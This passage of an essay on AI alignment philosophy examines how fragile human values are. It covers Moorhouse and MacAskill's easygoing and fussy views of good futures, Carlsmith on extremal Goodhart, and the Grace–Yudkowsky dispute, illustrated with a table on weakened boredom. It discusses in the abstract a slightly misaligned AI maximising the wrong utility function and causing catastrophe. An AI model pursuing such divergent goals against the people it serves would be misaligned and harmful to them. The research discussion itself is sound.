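| Humanity's contribution has a low limit, with bads subtracted from goods first | Easygoing | A large surplus of good is enough |

On the unlimited view, most futures are too small to come close to the best feasible one. Humans could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the best future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect the best uses of resources to be much better than nearly all others, because the best experiences seem much better than ordinary ones. A civilisation of free and happy people could therefore fill all of those galaxies and still fall far short of the best future.

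An upper limit on value helps only in special cases, because the result also depends on how a view counts bad things. Suppose x star systems full of good lives are worth 1 − 2^−x, so one system is worth 0.5 and the value never exceeds 1. Suppose also that bad systems subtract value by the same formula, and that a civilisation fills 10^22 systems, one of which is bad. If the view applies the formula to good and bad systems separately, the good systems are worth almost exactly 1 and the bad one subtracts 0.5, which halves the value of the future. If the view subtracts the number of bad systems from the number of good ones before applying the formula, the value is still almost exactly 1.

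The easygoing view also has a problem. If a future contains a million galaxies of good lives and a million galaxies of equally bad ones, they cancel out, and the future is no better than extinction. Adding one good star system raises its score to 0.5, even though the balance has hardly changed. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this makes the view implausible. They add that if the view sets a low limit on how good a future can be and no limit on how bad, it may imply that extinction is better than a small risk of a terrible future.

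These objections are about which moral theories are correct, but the low-information argument is about what people prefer. Someone may be content with a common-sense utopia even if philosophers show that her view has odd implications elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that the easygoing position feels natural.

A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that scoring futures as fractions of the best can be misleading. Even today's world with all its pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible. Such a low score suggests a barren world, though the people living in it could have very good lives.

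The classification also leaves out incomplete preferences, because it assumes that any two futures can be compared under a given view. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* acknowledges that this is a substantive assumption. If the woman doesn't rank a future with ten billion people against one with ten trillion, there may be no single best future for her, and "90 percent of the best" may be meaningless.

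### Small differences between people

If V never misjudges any outcome by more than one point out of a hundred, the future that maximises V is at most two points worse for the woman than the best one. The gap reaches two points when V overrates the chosen future by one point and underrates the best future by one point. Maximising a utility function can therefore lead to disaster only if the function is badly wrong about some possible outcome, though it may still be right about everything people have experienced.

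Carlsmith explains how this could happen with *extremal Goodhart*, a version of the rule that a measure becomes unreliable once people aim at it. U and V may agree well over familiar outcomes, but a powerful agent searches a much larger range, where they may stop agreeing. If they do, you should expect the outcome that scores highest on V to score about as well on U as a random outcome, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little to most people. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, since someone still has to explain when and why the agreement fails.

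He also quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but their theories lead to entirely different worlds when taken to extremes.

But this argument also applies to two humans. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of the best experience. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, have a lot in common with negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, but the classical utilitarians' ideal universe would be full of bliss and the negative utilitarians' might be empty. Even two classical utilitarians might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, and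 each might find the other's universe nearly worthless. If slight differences are always ruinous, another human's values are as dangerous as those of a slightly misaligned AI.

The usual reply is that humans share genes, bodies and upbringing, so they would come to agree on reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient empirical claim that nobody has defended. Without it, he says, the argument that small differences in values are ruinous would mean you couldn't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself next week, since you might read a book that changes your values a little. He doesn't accept this conclusion, and expects that many people would produce futures far better than one full of paperclips. So either human values converge enough, or a small difference isn't always ruinous.

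In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) doubts that small differences in values would be catastrophic. Carlsmith reports that she also points out that Yudkowsky's examples are particular kinds of slight difference. Removing boredom completely is very different from weakening it slightly. Suppose devising a new experience takes as much effort as having it twice, and each repeat is worth half as much to a person as the time before. An agent with the same boredom as that person has each experience twice before moving on. The table compares agents with weaker boredom.

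| Value of a repeat to the agent, compared with the time before | Times it has each experience | Share of the best result, by the person's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100% |
| 75% | 3 | 93% |
| 99% | 19 | 25% |
| 100% | No limit | Close to 0% |

Halving the agent's boredom loses only 7 percent of the value, which supports Grace's view. Nearly eliminating boredom loses three quarters, so Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't require boredom to be missing entirely. Whether human values are fragile therefore depends on how large the errors are and which values they affect.

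Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear if the argument for AI risk is changed slightly. They also think current alignment techniques are probably insufficient to prevent a catastrophe, in which case the errors may not be small. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* suggests that the disagreement depends on how superintelligence develops. Systems that rapidly improve themselves would probably maximise a utility function, but a large economy of AIs that build one another might favour reliable systems that pursue goals less single-mindedly. Such systems would be less likely to search for the extreme outcomes where U and V disagree.

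### What tolerance saves

If the woman's preferences are easygoing, a short specification may be enough. It has to cover essentials such as food, health, safety and freedom, but errors elsewhere will make her only slightly worse off. Dai's shortcut of writing down only the values that scale also saves information when the satiable values add little to the total. Preferences that are mainly about preventing suffering are even easier to satisfy. Carlsmith notes in a later essay that people who hold them would be comparatively content with a universe of rocks or paperclips.

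Fussy preferences don't allow these savings, but they can still be short. Wanting as many paperclips as possible is extremely fussy and fits on one line. When preferences are fussy, the agent needs every part of the utility function that could change which future is best, including any definition of pleasure or friendship that the function relies on. A fussy person therefore has to supply nearly all of the function's bits, whether it takes a thousand or a billion.

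If a fraction p of the futures that might happen anyway are good enough, a specification needs at least roughly log₂(1/p) bits to pick one of them, as with the harbour in the video game. In the toy model with five factors, picking a mostly-great future takes about 0.7 bits if the factors are averaged and 7.3 bits if they are multiplied. The 1 percent threshold for fussiness corresponds to only 6.6 bits. These figures apply only if somebody can already recognise a good future, and most of the information may be in the standard they use to recognise it.

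A pointer to people could supply that standard even for someone with fussy preferences. How inaccurate the pointer can be depends on whether similar people would reach the same values after reflection, a question Carlsmith separates from the fragility of value. They might, even if any slight difference in those final values would be ruinous. In that case, the agent could start from a somewhat inaccurate model of the woman and still find the right utility function. If reflection magnifies small differences instead, the result depends heavily on whose mind the agent starts from and how it carries out the reflection. Yudkowsky requires that the result of coherent extrapolated volition be good to live in, which is an easygoing standard. On the unlimited view, nearly all results that meet it could lose almost everything.
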